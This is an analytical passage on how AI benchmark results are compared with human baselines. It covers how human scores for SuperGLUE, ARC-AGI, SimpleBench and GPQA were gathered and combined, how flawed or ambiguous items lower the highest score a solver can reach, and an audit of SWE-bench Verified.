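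Another approach is to classify the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a cause to 8,573 failures, using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. *StateSight* coded 180 responses in which the models explained their answers. Of the 116 wrong ones, 72 misdescribed the picture and 41 followed a wrong procedure. Both sets of labels depend on what a model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

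Changing the test conditions gives firmer evidence of why models fail. When models could zoom and crop, failures caused by a missed clue fell from 154 to 110. Failures caused by mistaking an overlap in a flat image for alignment in real space barely changed, from 102 to 101. In one such question, a letter falls straight down from a shop sign. GPT-6 Astra answered that it would land on a stop sign, which lined up with the shop sign in the photograph but stood in a different place. Enlarging a photograph does not restore its depth, so weakness in judging depth explains these failures better than a hasty look does.

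### Whether the gap will last

The argument applies only to the model tested, not to its successors. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%. Models had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 earlier in 2026, but OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels.

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from photographs. Random plans would score 0, and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline are tied at 0.586. Both scores are averages and well below 1, so there may still be apartments that people draw well and the model gets wrong.

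## Which people count, and which of their scores?

Case B had a single human score, 55, because it assumed one group of competent people doing their best. Real baselines depend on whom researchers test, how they pay them and how they combine the answers. These choices can move the human score by tens of points even when the test items stay the same.

### Claims of superhuman performance

By 2023, language models had passed the human score on several well-known tests of reading and reasoning, and some researchers called the models superhuman. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores came from. On one of the tests, SuperGLUE, the best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten language tasks.

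On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the items the systems answered. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 of 3,245 items. People scored 89.0%, and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. With a sample that small, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead may be due to which questions people happened to get.

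The method of combining several people's answers into one score also differed between tasks. For WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the baseline of 80% was the average of individual scores. Most of the other baselines came from a majority vote, usually among five people. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. The same people could therefore provide a baseline of 80% or 94%, depending on the scoring method.

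Voting helps only when most people agree with the answer key. If five voters each have a 40% chance of matching the key, their majority matches it 32% of the time. When Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference, the majority disagreed with the key on three.

Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on six others. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the low rate explains some of the systems' lead on the low-paid task. The better-paid workers also had to score at or above the median in a training round to qualify, so pay is not the only reason they might have done better.

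They conclude that there was no sound evidence for superhuman performance or for the claim that people were still better. They ask benchmark designers to publish each person's answers so that readers can recalculate the baseline with a different statistic.

### Two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

ARC-AGI-1 is the first of three puzzle benchmarks now run by ARC Prize. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task.

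*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, on the 800 public tasks. Most workers received five tasks chosen at random, and about ten to twelve people tried each task.

| Result | 400 training tasks | 400 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
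| Average success, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The testers and the crowd workers had different tasks, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. The crowd workers had the public evaluation tasks, which have generally proved easier than the private ones the testers had, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC-AGI-2*. They also associate scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution. Two such people can show that the tasks are solvable, but not how well the general public would do.

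The crowd average also describes individual workers poorly. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% of workers solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. If every worker had the same 64% chance on each of five tasks, only about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of the difference comes from people who left after one or two tasks, since 242 of the 946 workers in this part of the study did not finish. The rest suggests large differences in skill or effort. LeGris and colleagues estimate that the average would lie between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on whether those who left would have failed or solved their remaining tasks.

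In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on another set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks using its cheaper setting. It did better than the average crowd worker and much worse than either of the two testers, so a headline could have said that it beat "humans" or that it fell short of them.

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) point out in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* that the human scores for MMLU came from crowd workers and those for MATH from six university students. They argue that results from groups chosen for convenience do not generalise to other people. They instead compared models with 56 populations of students who had taken an international eighth-grade mathematics test designed for representative samples.

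A representative sample is the best choice for a claim about people in general. It would be a poor choice for checking a question about industrial machines, because even a sound question may need a specialist to answer it. The people who wrote the benchmark are the least useful group for measuring difficulty, because they may know the trick in each question.

### Pay and effort

LeGris and colleagues paid workers $10, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly chosen task and adequately described their solution. For someone with five tasks, solving one more raised the expected payment by at most 20 cents. The researchers warn that their average scores describe internet workers paid at that rate and could change with different pay or time pressure. They consider the share of tasks that at least one person solved a more durable result, because it comes closer to measuring what people can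 do.

For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, Chollet and colleagues tested people in person. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts, 62% of which succeeded. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

This gave people a much stronger reason to solve tasks, but also a reason to skip the hard ones. Suppose a hard task takes ten minutes and the participant has a 20% chance of solving it. The expected bonus is $1, or 10 cents a minute. An easy task with a 90% chance of success is worth about $2 a minute if it takes 2.2 minutes, the median time for a success. Someone trying to earn the most would leave the hard task almost at once. The study counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a quick skip would lower the success rate as much as a failed serious attempt. Most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed,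 but this does not show how long they kept trying the hard ones.

The third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, also paid $5 per success. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a few participants rushed through the games and abandoned difficult ones to try more of the easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and said they had misunderstood the incentive, though they may have understood it correctly. Across all recorded attempts, half of the failures lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. Many people therefore gave up with time left, and some would probably have succeeded with more reason to continue. Giving up early probably lowered the measured success rate, whereas excluding the low-effort sessions raised it.

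### Several human scores for ARC-AGI-2

The 62% success rate includes attempts at tasks that were left out of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues also report 75% when they aggregate by task and 66% when they count attempts at individual test grids. The easier public training tasks may have raised these figures. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) gave its human panel's average as 60%, next to a much more prominent figure of 100%.

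The 100% measures panel solvability, the share of items that at least a set number of people solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the minimum as two people succeeding in two attempts or less, with nine or ten people trying each task on average. The figure is 100% because tasks that fell short were excluded from the benchmark. No individual earned that score. The average participant tried only about 33 of the 1,848 test grids, and the two successes could come from different people on each task.

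The rule was also slightly loose, because about a third of the tasks tested had more than one test grid, and a task could advance if two people each solved at least one of its grids. As a further check, two independent testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets.

The launch table compares these results with those for ARC-AGI-1, but it mixes statistics. It lists an average human score of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and notes that all scores allow two attempts, but 64.2% matches the crowd workers' average after three. With two attempts they averaged 60.2%, almost the same as the 60% listed for ARC-AGI-2. The table also lists 98% for ARC-AGI-1 under "at least 2 humans". This matches the score of the better of the two original testers, and also the 97.8% of public evaluation tasks that at least one crowd worker solved in two attempts. Neither figure is the share of tasks that at least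 two people solved.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an entry called Fields Model had scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks by December 2026. This is well above every published average for people on the benchmark, but anyone who compared it with the 100% figure would conclude that the system was still behind humans. That comparison does show that people have solved tasks the system fails, unless the remaining failures come from ambiguous tasks that a few people happened to interpret as intended.

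### "100% solvable" and 42% solved

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with short games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. To solve an environment, they have to finish every level the first time they play it. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. It has also published 342 human plays of the 25 public environments, which support several very different figures for human performance.

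| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Environments that at least two players solved | 25 of 25 (100%) | Can people solve this at all? |
| Plays that solved the whole environment | 145 of 342 (42%) | How often does one person's attempt succeed? |
| Environments that more than half of the players solved | 6 of 25 (24%) | Can most people solve this? |
| Environments that every player solved | 1 of 25 (4%) | Is this easy for nearly everyone? |

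The first measure is the right one for checking that an environment is sound. Two complete solutions are strong evidence of this because guessing is almost useless. ARC Prize tested the environments with up to a million random moves and required that these beat no level after the introductory one.

The 42% is the individual solve rate, the share of single human attempts that succeed, so it is the natural comparison for a model's success rate on single attempts. Excluding one environment, which people solved in only 15 of 54 plays, raises the rate to 45%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private environments used for official scores as significantly more difficult, so people may do worse on them.

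The third measure matters for the argument that a model lacks an ability most people have. In this sample, only six of the 25 environments were solved by a majority of players. A model that failed one of the other 19 would have done no worse than at least half of the people who tried it. But many of those people came close. In the environment bp35, only two of 14 players finished all nine levels, but at least ten finished six or more. Results for individual levels would therefore show more of what most people can do.

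Researchers may also want to know how the best person did, to see whether a machine has passed the limit of human skill so far, as when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov. But, as with GIM's best 15 participants, the top scores in a large group are partly luck. The ARC-AGI-3 study had 486 participants, who tried about nine environments each. If all of them had the same 42% chance of solving each environment, we would still expect two or three to solve at least eight out of nine. A fair test of the best people would give them a new set of items and count only the new results.

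The median person's score is useful when a few extreme results would distort the average. If four people finish a level in about 20 actions and a fifth takes 500, the average is about 116, but the median is still about 20. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarizing human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

### How much a two-of-ten rule can show

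Suppose an item has a true individual solve rate of *p*, and ten people try it independently. The chance that at least two succeed is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The second term is the chance that nobody succeeds, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does.

| True individual solve rate | Chance of passing the two-of-ten rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% |

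An item that nine out of ten people would fail still has about a one in four chance of passing. That chance rises with the number of testers, to about 42% with 14 people and 98% with 54. ARC Prize also sent failed environments back to their designers, who could revise and retest them. The revisions should have made the environments easier or clearer, but retesting also gave difficult environments another chance to pass by luck.

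An item selected this way also tends to look easier than it is if the same people's results serve as its baseline. Among items with a true solve rate of 10%, those that pass are solved by an average of 2.3 people out of ten, a recorded rate of 23%. A second group's expected solve rate on those items would still be only 10%. Researchers can avoid this error by using one group to choose the items and another to measure the baseline.

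Even without selection, results from ten or so people leave wide uncertainty about each item. Two solutions in 14 plays give a rate of 14%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 40% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). On tr87, another public environment, six of 12 players succeeded, for an interval of about 25% to 75%. The two intervals overlap, so people may find these environments about equally hard. But the results show that both are harder than r11l, which all ten players solved and whose interval starts at about 72%.

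*ARC-AGI-3* calls its entry requirement "easy for humans", which is too strong a description of an environment that two in ten people solve. That solve rate doesn't weaken the claim that people can solve every environment.

### Scoring a model against people's actions

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the share of environments it solves. For each level the model completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

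level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%, according to ARC Prize's scoring guide. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to model actions because it wants to penalize blind trial and error heavily. Without the square, the model that took 20 actions would score 50%.

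The level scores then go into a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A level can score up to 115%, so efficient play on one level can make up for slightly slow play on another. But an environment's score cannot exceed 100%, and a model that completes only the first four of five levels can earn at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

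This scoring measures how efficiently a model learns, but is easily misread as a measure of how much the model can solve. A model that finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, despite having solved the entire benchmark. In official runs, ARC Prize also stops a model when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A model that needed 100 actions where people needed 10 would therefore be stopped at about 50 and score zero on that level.

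A model's score can depend heavily on which person sets the baseline. In 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, to make it less sensitive to luck. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 26 and 50 actions, and a model takes 24. The model scores (12/24)² = 25% against the second-best player and (20/24)² ≈ 69% against the median player. ARC Prize found that the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The effect could be larger for models that complete most levels.

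The "median player" is the median of those who completed the level, so on a hard level they can be one of the best players in the group. On the last level of bp35, only two of the 14 players have a result. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle players. The baseline here is therefore the slower of the two finishers, who is also the second-best player, so the change of rule has no effect on this level.

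People would not average 100% on this scale. Most plays of the public environments ended before the last level, which limits their scores, and many of the people who finished were slower than the median. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 99.9%, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around the model, are therefore not comparable to the claim that people can solve 100% of the environments. The 99.9% score means that the model solved nearly everything in that set-up and was about as efficient overall as the median successful player.

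### SimpleBench: a baseline from nine people

SimpleBench is a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions. Its website gives a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people, and lists Claude Fable as the best model in 2026, with 81.9%. The site concludes that people without specialist knowledge outperform every model tested.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, models answer all 213 questions five times, while each person answered only some of them. A summary on the website Tabbit puts the number at 25 randomly selected questions per person, which would make about 225 human answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points.

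The true margin is probably wider, because nine people may not be typical of the population they came from. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible for a 25-question test, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%. Claude Fable's score is well inside that range, so we can't tell from these results whether it is better or worse than the average person in that population.

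The human scores are still good evidence about much weaker models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in an earlier version of SimpleBench's results, too far below the human baseline for sampling error to plausibly explain the gap. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76.4%, from late 2025, is harder to judge because it is near the lower end of the baseline's interval.

Before the current baseline, *Simple Bench* stated that English speakers could score 90% or more on SimpleBench. That could be true of some people even if the average is 83.7%. Whether a model has "passed humans" would then depend on which figure the reader uses.

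The study also has roughly one human answer per question, so it cannot show which questions most people solve. Having several people answer each question would fix this. A precise average is harder to get, because with the same spread of individual scores, it would take about 100 people to reduce the margin of error to two points. Even that margin is slightly larger than the gap between Claude Fable and the baseline.

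## What follows when people fail the items too?

In case B of the invented example, people and the model both failed 45 items. Because we made up the numbers, we know that 25 of these items were very hard and 20 were flawed. With a real benchmark, researchers would see only the 45 shared failures and would have to work out how many of those items a better solver could pass.

A low human score does not help much in telling a hard item from a flawed one. Suppose a third of a group gets each of two questions right. On the first, only that third knows the method. On the second, the wording allows three equally good answers and everyone gives one of them, but the answer key accepts only one. Teaching the method would raise the score on the first question, but more skill would not raise it on the second.

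### Telling a hard item from an ambiguous one

Specialists should do better than other people on an item that demands knowledge or skill, but not on a truly ambiguous one, where anyone can find a defensible answer. The comparison needs people who know the conventions of the field. For example, "the normal" to a surface may look vague to a lay reader, but a mathematician knows it means a line at right angles to the surface.

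A second check is to ask several experts to answer independently, without seeing the key.

| What independent experts answer | Most likely state of the item |
|---|---|
| Most give the keyed answer | Sound |
| Most give the same other answer | Wrong key |
| They split between two answers and can defend both | Ambiguous |
| Their answers scatter, or most give none | Very hard, or missing information |

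When experts disagree on an item's answer, researchers can show them each other's reasoning. The item was hard if one side then admits a mistake, and ambiguous if both sides still think the wording supports either answer.

Wrong answers can also cluster on one alternative, which can happen for more than one reason. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The puzzle is sound, and the cluster comes from a tempting mistake that people usually accept once they check the sum. If careful experts had clustered on 10 cents and stood by it, an error in the answer key would be the more likely cause.

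Clusters of identical wrong answers are most informative when a chance match is nearly impossible. In the ARC puzzles, even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible answers, because each cell can be any of ten colours. So two people who independently submit the same wrong grid have almost certainly followed the same alternative rule, and the designers can check whether that rule fits the examples as well as the intended one does.

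Finally, a later solver may reach the keyed answer. As with human successes, this shows that the item was solvable only if the solver did not guess. If the solver is a model, it also must not have seen the answer in training. Another failure does not settle whether the item is solvable.

### GPQA: questions that defeat people outside the field

The best-known example of comparing specialists with non-specialists is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field wrote the questions. An expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried the question with full web access but no AI assistants.

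The experts averaged 65% and the non-experts 34%, although the non-experts spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Since guessing would give 25%, a simple correction for guessing suggests that the experts knew the answer to about 53% of the questions (0.40/0.75) and the non-experts to about 12% (0.09/0.75). The experts would be unlikely to lead by this much if most of the questions were ambiguous, so the low non-expert score mostly reflects real difficulty.

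It does not show that every question is sound, because experts still missed about a third. Some later recognised clear mistakes of their own, and discounting these raises the experts' score to 74%. The remaining quarter could include both questions too hard even for specialists and questions with wrong answer keys.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how well two experts' answers can separate flawed questions from sound ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions are flawed, that an expert matches the answer key 25% of the time on a flawed question and 65% of the time on a sound one, and that the two experts' answers are independent.

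| | Flawed questions | Sound questions | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone answers | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Both experts match the key | 0.6 | 38.0 | under 2% |
| Both experts miss | 5.6 | 11.0 | 34% |

A question that both experts miss is worth checking, but it is still more likely to be hard than flawed. If both experts' answers match the key, the question is very probably sound, which is why GPQA Diamond includes only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

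Later models' scores are evidence about whether the answer key is right. In 2023 the best result with GPT-4 was 39% on the main set, only a little above the non-experts. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists Diamond scores for six models, from 92.6% to 96.0%, with Astra the highest. At 96.0%, Astra misses about eight of the 198 questions, so unless it has memorised wrong answers from the key, no more than a few per cent of the Diamond questions can be wrongly marked.

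The 2023 score was low mainly because the questions were hard and the models of the time could not yet match specialists. The Diamond results provide little evidence about the other 250 questions. These include the ones an expert missed, which are the most likely to be flawed.

### ARC-AGI-2: was 53% a ceiling?

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder case because its grid puzzles have no specialists. Chollet and colleagues asked participants about their occupation, technical experience, programming, mathematics and puzzle solving, and found no clear link between any of these and success.

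The dispute concerned the 120 semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but uses to test companies' models. A chart in the paper shows that an average of about 4.8 people solved each task. Nine or ten people tried each one, which implies an individual solve rate of roughly 48% to 53%, lower than any of the published averages.

People may have failed because many tasks were difficult, or because many had several equally valid answers and picking the intended one took luck. According to ARC Prize's launch announcement, some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, which is one reason for allowing two guesses. If ambiguity explained most of the human failures, even a perfect solver might not score far above 53%.

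The second guess makes so low a ceiling unlikely. Suppose a task has *m* equally good answers and the solver, who can see all of them, submits two. The chance that one matches the key is 2/m, for *m* of two or more:

- with two good answers, 100%
- with three, about 67%
- with four, 50%

The typical task would need nearly four equally good answers to limit a perfect solver to 53%. A milder version of the argument was more plausible. If 30% of the tasks had four good answers and the rest had one, the highest possible score would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%.

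There was already some evidence against a low ceiling. Two further testers had completed all the evaluation tasks to check that they were solvable. Participants also differed considerably in accuracy, and faster participants tended to be more accurate. We would expect this pattern if skill mattered, but not if everyone was choosing between equally good answers. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people who happened to get easier tasks would also have been faster and more accurate.

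The models' scores then settled most of the matter.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 (medium setting) | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Refinement system built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| 2026 | Gemini Deep Think | about 85% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, on the private competition tasks | 91.25% |

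In May 2025 the question of a ceiling hardly mattered. Chollet and colleagues regarded scores below 5% as noise, and a model at 3% was far behind the average person whatever the ceiling was. The question became important at the end of that year, when ARC Prize verified the 37.6% and 54% results, the second from a system that repeatedly revises a model's answers. If the ceiling had been 53%, that system would have reached it, and any further lack of progress would not have been evidence about AI.

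Instead, scores kept rising. GPT-6 Astra's 95.0% is the highest of these results. The latest, published on December 4, 2026, are from the ARC Prize competition. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

These scores put an upper limit on how many tasks can be harmfully ambiguous. If 95% is close to the maximum score, at most about 10% of the tasks could have four equally good answers, or about 15% could have three. The limits are approximate because a solver can guess luckily. A model could also learn the designers' habits from the public tasks and use them to choose the intended answer when several are valid.

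The scores do not rule out ambiguity as a cause of some human failures. When a task has two good answers, a solver who sees both can submit both and pass, but a person may notice only one and give up when it fails. Such ambiguity could have lowered the human average without lowering the maximum. The rest of the human failures probably came from difficulty and from people moving on early, which the payment scheme rewarded. The designers also seem to have underestimated how hard people would find some tasks, since more than 300 of the candidates they tested did not get the required two human solutions.

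An average person can therefore fail about half the tasks on a benchmark even when nearly all of them are solvable. A model that scores 53% on such a benchmark matches the average person but still has a lot of room to improve.

### Problems that no person had solved

The human solve rate on open problems in mathematics is zero by definition. These problems remain after people have solved the easier ones, so they are selected by human failure. Humanity's Last Exam similarly kept only questions that leading models got wrong.

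Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and solves 50 of them.

A score of 5% here would mean that the model had answered dozens of questions that nobody had settled before, although the same score would be terrible on a school mathematics test. Missing the other 95% would not be evidence that the model is weaker than people, because people had not solved those questions either.

The 50 solutions would not necessarily show great ability, though, because open problems include both famous ones that generations of mathematicians have failed to solve and obscure ones that few people have tried. Solving an obscure problem may show only that someone finally spent time on it.

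Partial progress on an unsolved problem can be valuable. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. All three results would score zero on a test that gave credit only for a proof of the original conjecture.

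Models have completely solved some open problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network where cutting a single link never splits off a part, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The same model had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, which people can finish. Whether people fail at a problem is therefore a poor guide to what will be hard for a model.

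Nobody knows the highest achievable score on the problems that remain open. A problem may ask for a proof of a false conjecture, in which case only a disproof is possible. A few conjectures can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, looked like any other hard problem until mathematicians showed in the twentieth century that it was one of these.

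### When the difficulty is itself a conjecture

Some problems seem hard for every possible solver, human or machine. 3-SAT was the standard example for many years. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ checks, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

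Researchers had found faster methods, but the worst-case time of all of them still grew exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this was unavoidable, meaning that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems. Computer scientists used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard.

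The hypothesis was unproven. The evidence for it was that many able people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, but they had not tried every possible method.

Unlike human failure, a proof of difficulty sets a limit that holds for both people and machines and that no future discovery will remove. Suppose someone must put ten names in order by comparing two at a time. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 of them, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 22 comparisons.

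### Showing that an item can be solved

Designers can sometimes prove that an item is solvable before they test anyone on it, for example by starting from the answer. To make a 3-SAT problem, the designer first picks values for the variables and then writes only conditions that those values meet. To make a factoring problem, the designer multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the product. People may never solve a large problem built this way, but the designer still knows that it has a solution.

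A machine-checked proof does the same for a mathematics problem. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. The check works even if the reader could not have found the proof or cannot follow it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

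For practical work, a professional's finished product shows that the job is possible, provided the professional had the same instructions and files. None of these methods shows how many people could solve the item, or whether a particular test gives enough time and the right tools.

### The Remote Labor Index: work that professionals had finished

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 240 completed freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took over 100 hours.

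The professional who did the work also supplied the brief and the files, so these probably contain what is needed. Reviewers asked freelancers for missing material and removed projects that required contact with a client. These checks matter because an AI agent in this test cannot ask what a vague instruction means, something a freelancer can usually do.

Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent passes. Detailed checklists proved unreliable in early trials because a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

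In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Someone had completed each project, so it was very unlikely that the agents failed because the work was impossible. Without the finished deliverables, readers could reasonably have asked whether the briefs were too vague or the demands unrealistic.

The finished work amounts to a human score of 100%, but this is an extreme case of panel solvability, because one professional completed each project and no individual did them all. An animator would probably fail most of the engineering projects, so a single person's score across the whole index could be very low. The agents, at 2.5%, were therefore far behind a workforce of specialists, but not necessarily behind a typical worker attempting every project.

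The marking also leaves some doubt. Evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's and may favour it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). When evaluators reject almost everything, we can therefore infer little from high agreement about how they handle borderline work. At an acceptance rate of 41%, random judgements would agree only about half the time, so 94% agreement would be much stronger evidence of consistent marking.

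The acceptance rate has since reached that level. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the model, released in November 2026, had an automation rate of 41.3% at its high-effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This means Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on nearly 100 projects, up from about six for the best agent 13 months earlier.

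The projects were feasible in 2025, so the rise reflects better models and better software around them. The 58.7% of projects that Claude Fable 5.2 still fails are feasible too. For some of them, evaluators might also judge a second professional's work to be worse than the original. To measure how often that happens, researchers could have other freelancers redo a sample of the projects and mix their work with the AI's so that evaluators could not tell which was which.

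## How much of a low score comes from flawed items?

Flawed items caused 20 of the model's 60 failures in case B of the invented example, but only three in case A. For a real benchmark, finding this number requires an audit, in which people or AI systems re-examine the items one by one. Audits of several widely cited tests have found flaws in a sixth to a third of the items. Working out how many points a model loses because of those flaws is harder.

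### Kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is a wrong answer in the key. Humanity's Last Exam had a question about the location of the damage in a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. According to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of the exam, the answer in the key was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, but the right answer was the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

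An item can also leave out information the solver needs, like the question that asks about a curve without giving its equations. At worst, the task is impossible, as with some of the River Crossing puzzles that Apple researchers gave to reasoning models.

Other items have several valid answers, but the answer key lists only one. If a question asks for a prime number between 10 and 20 and the key lists 13, a model that answers 17 loses the point.

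Automatic tests in programming benchmarks can reject correct work in much the same way. In one item, a date-entry form in Django, a toolkit for building websites, crashes when someone submits a very large year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the tests accept a fix only if it returns the text "0-0-0" for such a date, a requirement missing from the bug report. A fix that returns the submitted values stops the crash but fails the tests.

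Tests can also be too weak and accept incomplete work. This raises scores, so it can't explain a low one, but it can mask the effect of the other flaws.

### The attainable maximum

For a test of *N* items, the attainable maximum (the highest score that correct work can earn) is:

attainable maximum = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

Here *q* is the chance that a correct response to the item matches the key. It is 1 for a sound item, 0 for an item with a wrong key, and 1/2 for a question with two equally good answers and only one in the key. A test with 80 sound items, 10 wrong keys and 10 two-answer questions has an attainable maximum of (80 + 0 + 5)/100 = 85%. This is a perfect solver's average score; a lucky one could reach 90%.

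In this example 20% of the items are flawed, but the flaws cost only 15 points.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each time, the model receives one report or request and the project's code, and writes a change. It passes if its change satisfies tests that it never sees. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix.

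OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit covered the 138 items (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

| Finding | Share of the 138 items | Number of items |
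|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a detail of the code that the description leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra functions that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

An item of the first kind asks the model to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails. An item of the second kind describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

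Of the audited items, 59.4%, or about 82, had serious flaws. If correct work always fails on those 82 items and always passes on the rest, the highest attainable score would be (500 − 82)/500, or about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, would then be about 3 points below the maximum, rather than the 19 points implied by a maximum of 100%. That score means the model solved about 405 items and failed 95, so if all 82 flawed items were among the failures, it failed only about 13 sound items.

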